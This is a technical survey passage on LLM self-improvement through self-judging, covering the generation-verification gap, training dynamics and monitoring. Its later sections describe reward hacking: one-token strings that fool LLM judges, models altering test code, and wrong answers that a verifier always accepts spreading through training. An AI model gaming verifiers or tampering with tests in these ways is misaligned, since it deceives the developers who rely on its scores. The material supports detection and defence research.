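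Suppose the task is to combine 4, 6 and 25 to make 94. Finding 25 × 4 − 6 takes some search, but checking it takes two operations. Confidence measures how predictable each token was as the model wrote it, so it may be just as high for the wrong expression 25 × 4 + 6. If we ask the model to check that expression, it can work out that the result is 106 and reject it. The model can catch the error without any new facts because it does more computation on an easier problem.

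Checking someone's date of birth is different because the model has to recall the same fact it needed to answer the question. If it learned the wrong date, it will probably approve its own mistake.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity that an engineer can measure before any training. Let *f* be the model that answers and *g* the model that judges, which may be the same one. The judge gives each answer a score, and a rule turns the score into a weight *w*, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The reweighted model *f*[*w*] gives each answer a probability proportional to *f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(*x*, *y*). If *Q* is the average quality of a model's answers, the generation-verification gap is

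$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = Q(f[w]) - Q(f).$$

When quality means correctness, the gap on a single question is the covariance between *w* and correctness, divided by the average weight. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this becomes

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)\,J}{q},$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *J* is Youden's index and *q* is the share of answers the judge accepts. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a question five times and gets it right three times. The judge accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60 to 66.7 percent and the gap is 6.7 points.

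The experiments measured the gap for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. In one method, the score was the probability the judge gave to the word "Correct". In others, the judge reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. Written reasoning was more reliable. It produced a positive gap on maths problems for medium-sized and large models, while the one-word method sometimes produced no positive gap for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

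The table shows their results for the Qwen-2 family. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, Natural Questions is a trivia benchmark, and the Sudoku puzzles are 4 × 4.

| Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: gap with a written score | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 6.5% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
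| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

The trivia results fit the date-of-birth example, since even the largest model gained almost nothing from judging its answers. The Sudoku results are more surprising, because a short program can check a grid, yet only the models with 70 billion parameters or more could do it well enough to benefit. For the 72B model, filtering would have roughly tripled accuracy, from 8.8 to 25.8 percent. So a task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

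Song and colleagues found that the gap was zero or negative for small models with nearly all methods. Their conclusion that small models can't improve themselves is slightly too strong, because the 0.5B model had a gap of 3.4 points on GSM8K with one version of the one-word method. They also found that when the judge gave a written score, the *relative* gap, which divides each question's gap by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. The plain gap showed no such trend, partly because a strong model has fewer mistakes left to remove.

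The gap also depends on which model judges and which model answers. With the one-word method, a 72B judge raised the accuracy of the 0.5B model's answers by 24.9 points, but a 0.5B judge lowered the accuracy of the 72B model's answers by 4.1 points.

### How the gap closes

A positive gap shrinks over repeated rounds of self-training. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. With the one-word method, it fell that far after one round. Pass@k rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, so the models' answers were also becoming less varied.

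We would expect this from a model that judges answers consistently. Like a fixed program used as a filter, it has fewer wrong answers left to reject after each round.

Measuring the gap separately also avoids crediting the judge with improvements it didn't cause. After one round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to formatting, since the models had learned to put the answer where the scoring program looked for it. The overall change in accuracy from before to after training includes this formatting gain.

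Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed equations for the whole course of training. In their procedure, the model writes 16 answers to each question and scores them. It discards those with a score below 0.5 and trains on the remaining answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The solver's uncertainty *U*ₛ is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary answer, and the verifier's uncertainty *U*ᵥ is the same quantity for the selected answers. Lower values count as better. With *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, they assume that

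$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b), \qquad \alpha>\beta\ge 0.$$

The gap therefore drives both improvements, and the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for *G* alone, with the solution

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}.$$

The gap shrinks exponentially to *b*/*k*, and by then the solver's uncertainty has fallen by

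$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right).$$

If the selected answers never improve (β = 0), the solver closes the initial gap, except for a remainder of *b*/*k*, and then stops improving. If the selected answers improve half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice as much, because the answers it learns from keep getting better.

Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, for ten epochs on two sets of maths problems with two kinds of judging prompt. Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well (*R*² above 0.9 in every case). This only weakly supports the theory, because an exponential with a free starting point, end point and rate fits most curves that level off. The uncertainties also come from the model's own probabilities, so a model that became more certain of its mistakes could produce the same curves. Accuracy did rise in these runs,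 from 30.3 to 43.9 percent on the MATH training questions and from 73.4 to 87.7 percent on GSM8K.

The 2025 version says the first few epochs are enough to predict the final result, but its fits use all ten. The published version, *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2026), instead describes estimating the limit by fitting the theory to the experimental results. Such a fit helps describe a finished run but is less useful for deciding whether to start one.

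They also tested whether a little outside data could raise the limit, by replacing some of the selected answers with 3,000 from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-training alone, average accuracy on MATH rose by 0.6 points for Phi-4-mini and 2.3 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it hardly changed for Phi-4-mini and fell by 1.2 points for Llama. In that last case, the outside answers were slightly less accurate than the ones Llama itself had selected, so they were unlikely to help.

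In the theory, the final result depends on how much outside data the model gets but not on when. The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. After twelve epochs of training on MATH, adding the data at the start, evenly throughout or near the end gave results within 0.7 points of each other for Phi-4-mini and 2.2 for Llama. Data added near the end needed the longer training to take effect.

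### Noise and shared errors

Chojecki attributes the frequent failure of self-judging to noise. His Hallucination Barrier assumes a judge that is well aligned with true quality (ρ about 1) but as noisy as the answers. If each noise term has a variance of *n* times the squared length of the true gradient, his condition for guaranteed improvement becomes

$$2n < \frac{2}{\eta L} - 1.$$

Suppose η*L* is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 19. With *n* = 10, the left-hand side is 20 and the condition fails. But if the developer asks the judge ten times and averages the scores, and the errors are independent, the judge's noise falls from 10 to 1. The left-hand side is then 11, so the condition holds without outside help.

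Chojecki recommends groups of judges for this reason. He also warns that a model judging itself inherits its own blind spots. If we put the omitted systematic error *b* back into the calculation, the first-order gain from a step is

$$\eta\left(\rho\,\lVert g\rVert^2 + g\cdot b\right),$$

where *g* is the gradient of the true test score. If the shared errors point far enough in the wrong direction, this is negative for any step size and any number of verdicts. The barrier in the formula is therefore the one that repetition can remove.

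The two kinds of error behave differently. In a small example, a model is right 30 percent of the time. One judge is noisy and gives the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, with fresh errors on every call. Another judge accepts every right answer, but it also accepts the 60 percent of wrong answers that come from a misconception it shares with the model. Both judges have a *J* of 0.4. In each round the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly.

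| Judge | *J* | Accuracy after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, one verdict | 0.40 | 50% | 84% |
| Noisy, majority of nine verdicts | 0.80 | 80% | 99.7% |
| Shared misconception, one verdict | 0.40 | 42% | 42% |
| Shared misconception, majority of nine verdicts | 0.40 | 42% | 42% |

The second judge removes all the mistakes it can detect in the first round, so running it again changes nothing. Adding a judge that misses different mistakes would help. If another model rejected half of the answers based on the misconception, and the developer kept only answers that both judges accepted, accuracy would rise to 59 percent.

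To find out which kind of error dominates, an engineer can run the judge several times on the same answers already labelled wrong. More calls will help if the verdicts vary from call to call, but not if the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give an example in which the solver and the judge, both the same model, appear to share an error. A sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The problem is to find the value the sequence approaches, rounded down. Qwen3-8B took the simple average of the first 2020 terms, answered 1010, and accepted that answer when acting as judge. The correct answer is 1347, because the later starting numbers stay in the averaging window longer and so count more.

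Measurements by Song and colleagues also give some indirect evidence of correlated errors. When Qwen-2 7B judged its own answers to GSM8K with the one-word method, the gap was 4.7 points. Judges with only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did slightly better on the same answers, with gaps of 4.9 and 5.3, and the 72B judge reached 11.5. We would expect the 7B model to judge better than much smaller ones, so something seems to have handicapped it on its own answers. But with written scores, the 7B model did slightly better than the 1.5B judge, so the pattern isn't consistent.

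The evidence is weaker still for self-preference, where a judge favours answers because it wrote them. In the same study, every model gave its own answers a score of 10 more often than any other score. Song and colleagues call this self-bias, but a judge that gave every answer a 10, whoever wrote it, would produce the same result. A proper test would compare how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts equally plausible wrong answers from another model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how large either effect is in the best current models.

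Asking the same model to judge an answer in different ways can expose different errors. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the results of three judging methods correlated at only 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed all three improved the filter in almost all cases. But each method judged each answer only once, so part of the low correlation must be noise, and the improvement doesn't show that the methods consistently miss different errors.

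### Training on answers the model has approved

Lee and Liang, whose unfiltered samples made Qwen3-4B worse at programming, combined repeated and varied judging in a method called Self-Verified Distillation. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution has to pass three checks:

- The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then judges whether the guess matches the real question.
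- The model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
- The model judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

Each of the three checks runs five times, and the model keeps a solution only if all 15 verdicts are positive. It then trains on the first accepted solution to each question. This rule is so strict that it requires many candidates. If each verdict on a correct solution had an independent 95 percent chance of being positive, all 15 would be positive only 46 percent of the time.

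Lee and Liang took training questions from public collections and removed the answers. About 53,000 questions were in maths, 26,000 in science and 9,000 in programming. They tried nine settings, combining one, four or eight solutions per question with one, three or five repetitions of each check. The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B's accuracy, in points, averaged over two test benchmarks in each field.

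| Field | No filter | Eight solutions, five repetitions | Range over the nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.4 | +8.4 | +1.5 to +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 | +2.3 to +6.6 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +4.2 | −1.3 to +4.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the maths gain as 16.7 points, the sum over the two benchmarks. The filter mattered most in programming, where all nine settings did better than no filter. In science, five of the nine did worse. In maths, eight did better, but only the setting with the strictest filter and the most candidates gained more than 4.4 points. That setting also had the highest validation scores in maths and programming, so luck on the test questions is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

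A simpler filter, which asked the model five times only whether the solution was correct, raised the maths average by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full filter. The full filter's varied questions may have caught more kinds of error, but it also required 15 positive verdicts instead of five, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of strictness. Lee and Liang report no error rates for either filter.

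They also used the full filter at test time without training the model. This took up to 168 model calls per problem and reached 68.0 percent on AIME 2026 and 45.3 percent on HMMT, another maths competition. The trained model reached 69.3 and 46.0 percent with one call per problem. Training had in effect stored the benefit of judging in the model's parameters, as sharpening theory suggests it can.

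The procedure used no answers to the training questions, and no program checked the solutions. The outside information came from the questions, the researchers' judging prompts and the labelled validation problems that Lee and Liang used to choose when to stop training. This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can improve it for one round. Lee and Liang didn't test whether a second round would help, and the second round is when Song and colleagues' gap began to close.

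### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on Countdown, the kind of number puzzle in the 94 example. Each model judged whether its own expression followed the rules and hit the target. They used 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for validation.

The reward in this experiment was almost certainly the model's own verdict, although the paper's description is ambiguous. It says the ground truth scoring function, a program that evaluates the expression, was used "for reward score computation". Read literally, this would make the experiment ordinary training with an external verifier. But the paper compares self-verification with a separate condition that trains on the true reward, and it later calls the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training". It also plots how often the reward agreed with the truth. This agreement dropped around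 step 200 before settling somewhere above 50 percent, but it would have been perfect throughout if the program had supplied the reward. The program was therefore almost certainly used to monitor training and to provide the reward in the comparison condition.

With self-verification, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base both reached higher validation accuracy than with a confidence-based reward, and their true accuracy kept rising even though the models often misjudged their own answers. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

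He et al. tried two judging prompts. The 1.7B base model improved only with the longer one, while the instruction-trained version improved with both. The short prompt listed four conditions to verify. The longer one told the model not to look for a solution of its own and set out the checks in order, including how to handle an empty or invalid answer.

The outside information here is the complete rule for a correct answer, which the researchers wrote into the prompt. He et al. argue that such rewards scale better than confidence because a procedure that checks arithmetic stays equally reliable as the model improves. That is true when a program runs the procedure, but not when a model does, as the drop in agreement around step 200 shows. A few lines of code can check a Countdown answer perfectly, so the experiment shows that self-judging can work but gives no reason to use it on this task.

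### Teaching the judge to see its own mistakes

A model that misses a mistake may still recognise it when shown a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan used this to train a judge. They gave Qwen3-8B a problem, a failed attempt and a reference solution, and asked for a verdict with an explanation of the error. They then trained a second copy, which didn't see the reference solution, to match the first copy's probabilities for each verdict and explanation. They also rewarded this copy for correct verdicts, using the known answers. At test time, the judge comments on an attempt without seeing a reference solution, the model revises the attempt, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

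The tests used "hard" maths problems, which Qwen3-8B solved less than 20 percent of the time, and the "hardest" problems, which it never solved in 32 attempts. On the hard problems, accuracy after the last round was 20.6 percent with the untrained judge and 27.4 percent with the trained one. On the hardest, accuracy reached 5.5 percent with the trained judge. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8 percent on the hard problems and 2.7 percent on the hardest without a judge.

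The difference was much larger on science questions. The untrained judge left accuracy on the hard ones almost unchanged, at 11.4 percent versus 11.5 without a judge, while the trained judge raised it to 42.4. Since both judges began as the same model, the training must have taught it to recognise errors it previously missed. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly on the maths problems, so most of the benefit came from learning what was wrong with an attempt.

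The explanations are still unreliable. In one example, the trained judge rejected a wrong answer about a slow watch on the grounds that the elapsed time wasn't 140 hours, then recalculated the time and got 140 hours.

DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a maths model from DeepSeek, gets its outside information from people instead. According to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeek used human ratings of the judge's feedback to train a "meta-verifier", a second model that grades the feedback. Wu and Raghunathan tried a version of this with GPT-5.2 as the grader and found little effect. They didn't have access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they didn't test the original method.

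The trained judge can also improve the model that writes the solutions. In one experiment, training started from a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved. The model revised its attempts in response to the judge and earned a reward if the final attempt matched the known answer. Its first attempts became more accurate too, rising from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the hardest, with no judge at test time. The same amount of additional ordinary training brought no gain.

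In a comparison on both sets of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent with the trained judge and to 29.8 percent when the model judged itself without that training. Wu and Raghunathan describe the second variant as using no reference solutions, but known answers apparently still determined the reward. Practice at revising, with an answer key to score the result, was therefore enough for most of the first-attempt improvement, without a better judge. The trained judge made a larger difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3 percent with it and 39.4 percent without it.

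## Detecting when the model learns to satisfy the verifier instead of the task

Reward hacking means raising the verifier's score without doing the task better. A low verifier error rate before training can't rule it out, because that rate is an average over the original model's answers. Training makes accepted answers more common, including wrong ones, so a kind of wrong answer that was too rare to affect the average can later make up most of the model's output.

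### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of those. Another 1 percent are wrong but always pass, perhaps because they contain a phrase that triggers acceptance. The remaining 69 percent are ordinary mistakes, which pass 30 percent of the time. The overall false positive rate is (0.01 + 0.69 × 0.3)/0.70 = 0.31, so *J* is 0.49, almost the same as for the 80/30 verifier in earlier examples.

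In each round the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly. After *k* rounds, the shares of correct answers, always-accepted errors and ordinary errors are in the ratio

$$0.30\times 0.8^k \;:\; 0.01 \;:\; 0.69\times 0.3^k.$$

| Round | Correct | Always-accepted errors | Ordinary errors | Acceptance rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 46% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 53% | 2% | 45% | 58% | 0.47 |
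| 3 | 84% | 5% | 10% | 76% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 89% | 7% | 4% | 79% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 89% | 9% | 2% | 81% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 85% | −0.20 |
| 16 | 46% | 54% | 0% | 91% | −0.20 |
| 30 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 99% | −0.20 |

The first rounds remove ordinary mistakes, and accuracy rises to 89.4 percent. But a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are ones the verifier always accepts, so the false positive rate rises towards 1 and *J* turns negative. From then on, each round lowers accuracy. The acceptance rate rises through all 30 rounds, so an engineer who watched only that rate would think the model was steadily improving.

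The errors take over because the verifier keeps rejecting a fifth of the correct answers at random. If it accepted every correct answer, the always-accepted errors would not increase relative to correct answers, and their share would level off at 0.01/0.31, or 3.2 percent. This may be why rare harmful triggers usually died out in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where the verifier accepted every correct answer. In a real network, though, an error can have a further advantage, because a phrase that passes on every question can spread between questions through shared parameters, while correct answers differ from question to question.

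Labelling answers before training would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 200 would contain, on average, two errors that the verifier always accepts, and 13 percent of such samples would contain none. Even two would be hard to notice among about 43 wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

### How far a model can push an imperfect score

Chojecki describes this loss of verifier quality with a simple formula. With ρ as the alignment term from the variance inequality and θ as the model's parameters, it is

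$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \approx -\gamma\left\lVert\frac{d\theta}{dt}\right\rVert, \qquad \gamma>0.$$

Alignment therefore falls in proportion to how far the parameters move. When alignment drops below a critical value, the variance inequality no longer guarantees progress. For small ρ, that value is roughly η*L*(*n*_G + *n*_V)/2. With curvature *L* = 1, step size η = 0.01 and both noise terms equal to 10, the critical value is about 0.1.

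Chojecki presents this as a heuristic and gives no estimate of γ. It can't be true of every verifier, because the rules of Go don't become a worse guide to winning as a program improves. In the worked example, *J* drops quickly and then stays at −0.2 rather than declining steadily. The advice that follows from the heuristic, to renew the verifier periodically, is still useful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured such a decline. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*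 sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

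Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus such noise, and the true score is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true score on average, so the proxy overstates progress but the true score keeps rising. The fall must therefore come from noise with a different distribution or from systematic errors.

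Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit a language model to preference data directly, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how these models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with distance from the starting model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the win rates from declining.

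Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the data contain *M* comparisons and the model may move a KL divergence of at most *K* from the original, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

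where *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to the original can't concentrate much on the best answers. The second applies because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log *N*) above average.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance in the results. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about a quarter, so adding data has strongly diminishing returns.

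The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, but the theory doesn't give its exact size because *p* is unknown in practice. The formula also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, so it indicates when further optimisation stops helping but not how much harm it does. A budget derived from best-of-*n* sampling doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

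### A leaky test suite

Test suites also accept wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which the test suites for 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. To measure how much this harms training, Zhang compared two versions of the same procedure and preregistered the main hypotheses and tests.

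In both versions, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier, about three per task, while the other used a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. The tasks, random seeds and computing budget were the same. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and scored all the models on 292 other tasks with the larger kind of test suite.

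The models trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the comparison models, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. However, both versions improved on the original model by only about two points on average, so the data are compatible with the leaky tests having reduced the gain by about a third.

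Zhang then examined all 2,821 cases in which the leaky tests had rewarded a program that the larger suite rejected. Only 47.6 percent of these programs were really wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 61 percent. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. An earlier version of the audit put the share of wrong programs at 68.8 percent, before Zhang identified more of these unrelated failures. A stricter test suite can therefore also misjudge programs, and counting all its rejections as bugs would have roughly doubled the apparent number of bugs. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families, the shares of wrong programs were 45.4 and 62.8 percent.

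Wrong programs made up 14.5 percent of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. The share stayed about the same, as the worked example predicts when correct answers always pass, because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. The untrained models had already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught the models to look for weak tests. Runs of 800 steps with the other two model families also showed no growth, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

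In about 12 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive training weight went to mistakes. This could still cause problems in longer runs. The study covers only small models and short tasks, where a wrong program usually looks like a real attempt at the task.

### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Hacking the verifier does far more damage when one easy trick works on almost any question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The trained model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them.

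Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on questions from many subjects. Zhao and colleagues trained one of the judges, Master-RM-7B, to reject such strings.

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Most successful string |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
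| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen judge accepts "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a full response 70.5 percent of the time, so a model that solves half the questions can earn more reward by writing only that sentence. The strongest judges rarely made this mistake, but a model could still learn to exploit an error that occurs 4 percent of the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help, as we would expect when the error is systematic. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

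In programming tasks, a model may be able to interfere with the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to do this in the company's production training environments also became misaligned in unrelated evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result by training four open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems whose test software had three deliberate weaknesses.

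When the prompt described the weaknesses but asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to do so in most settings. In a second set of runs, the models instead learned of the weaknesses from about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. Both OLMo models then learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider effects were less consistent. In the document-trained OLMo runs, the average misalignment rate across the tests was 5.7 to 12.8 percent. Most of the increase came from one test, about framing a colleague, which one model failed 65 percent of the time. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so hacking was not the only cause. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that learned to hack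 and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. Hacking is easy to reproduce, but the wider misalignment seems to depend on the model and how it learned to hack.

A small number of bad examples may be enough to teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code*, an environment in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or alter the program that checks it, so they could measure exactly how often a model cheats. They found that models could learn to cheat from fine-tuning data in which as few as 1 percent of the examples contained cheating. In self-training, an outcome filter can let such examples into the next round's training set.

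### When every label is correct

Removing every hacked answer from the training data does not necessarily stop the model from hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests in the prompt, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. With a system prompt that encouraged this, it did so 28 percent of the time.

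They then selected only honest solutions, checked them with a language model and by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 that remained. They left the prompt that had encouraged hacking out of the training data. The trained model hacked *more* often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt in, hacking became less common.

The implied score *q*/*p* explains how this can happen. The training texts came from the model with the encouraging prompt (*q*), but the update was applied to the model without it (*p*). Fine-tuning therefore favoured whatever the prompt had made more likely. The filter removed hacked solutions but kept the reasoning that came before the honest ones. Half of these texts mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. One discussed the option of building "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect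 expectations" before solving the problem properly.

Training GPT-4o on the same data also increased hacking. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often. They hacked less after the training, but still more than when the encouraging prompt was kept in the data. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this kind of programming task and did not try training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning accounts for the whole effect. They also doubt that this mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models. The practical lesson for self-training is to avoid generating data with a prompt that encourages behaviour the final model shouldn't have.

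### Monitoring a training run

The following procedure needs a trusted way to label a few hundred answers per round. A slow, expensive method is acceptable because it doesn't have to score the whole training set.

1. Set aside questions that the model never trains on, and score the answers with a check that is independent of the training verifier. New questions alone aren't enough, because a phrase that fools a judge in training will fool the same judge on a held-out question. The main limit is precision. With 500 answers per round, a fall in accuracy from 89 percent has to reach about four points before it stands out from sampling noise. In the worked example, that happens at round 8, three rounds after the peak. A held-out check also misses behaviour that its questions don't bring out. Anthropic reported in 2026, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that its audits before release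 had not warned of the severe misalignment it later found.

2. Plot the verifier's score and the trusted score after each round, and estimate *J* again from the current model's answers. *J* can give an earlier warning than accuracy. At round 4 of the example, 200 labelled answers would contain about 23 wrong ones, enough to estimate *J* as 0.05 ± 0.19. That is clearly below the initial 0.49, even though accuracy is still rising. A gap between the two scores isn't proof of harm, since Zhang's leaky tests inflated the reward with little effect on held-out tasks. Nor does a low *J* always mean hacking, since it also falls to zero once a fixed program has removed every error it can detect.

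3. Read the answers with the highest scores and those whose probability has grown most since the last round. Look for phrases shared by answers to different questions, sudden changes in length, and code that touches the tests. Before training, also give the verifier blank answers, single words and solutions cut off after the first sentence. Chojecki suggests a measure that can summarise what this inspection finds, the share of outputs that are both near the top of the verifier's ranking and near the bottom of the true one. Divide it by the share of outputs that count as top-scored, because otherwise even a complete failure can look small. If all of the top 10 percent are bad, the undivided measure is still only 0.1.

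A pass-or-fail verifier doesn't rank the outputs that pass, so an engineer has to sample from all of them. Some errors also leave no visible pattern. In Zhang's study, the 55 confirmed wrong programs for the most frequent persistent bug were all different. The model's written reasoning may not help either, because some of Golechha and colleagues' models reasoned honestly about the problem and then hacked anyway. Another language model can do part of the reading, but Zhang found that this works better on a weak model's mistakes. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared a random false positive with a random correct program, it ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time if a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written them, but 62 percent of the time if it had written them itself.

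4. Decide before training when to stop. A reasonable rule is to stop when the interval for *J* includes zero, or when the trusted score falls below its best value by more than sampling noise, and then to return to the best earlier checkpoint. In the example, the first condition would probably end training at round 4, within a point of the highest accuracy. A limit on KL divergence is a useful additional safeguard, but it has to come from earlier runs with the same training method. A KL penalty doesn't replace the rule. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Stopping also doesn't undo what the model has learned, and at round 4 of the example 7 percent of its answers are already always-accepted errors. Once the trusted score has helped choose a checkpoint, it tends to overstate that checkpoint's quality, so the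 final test needs fresh questions.

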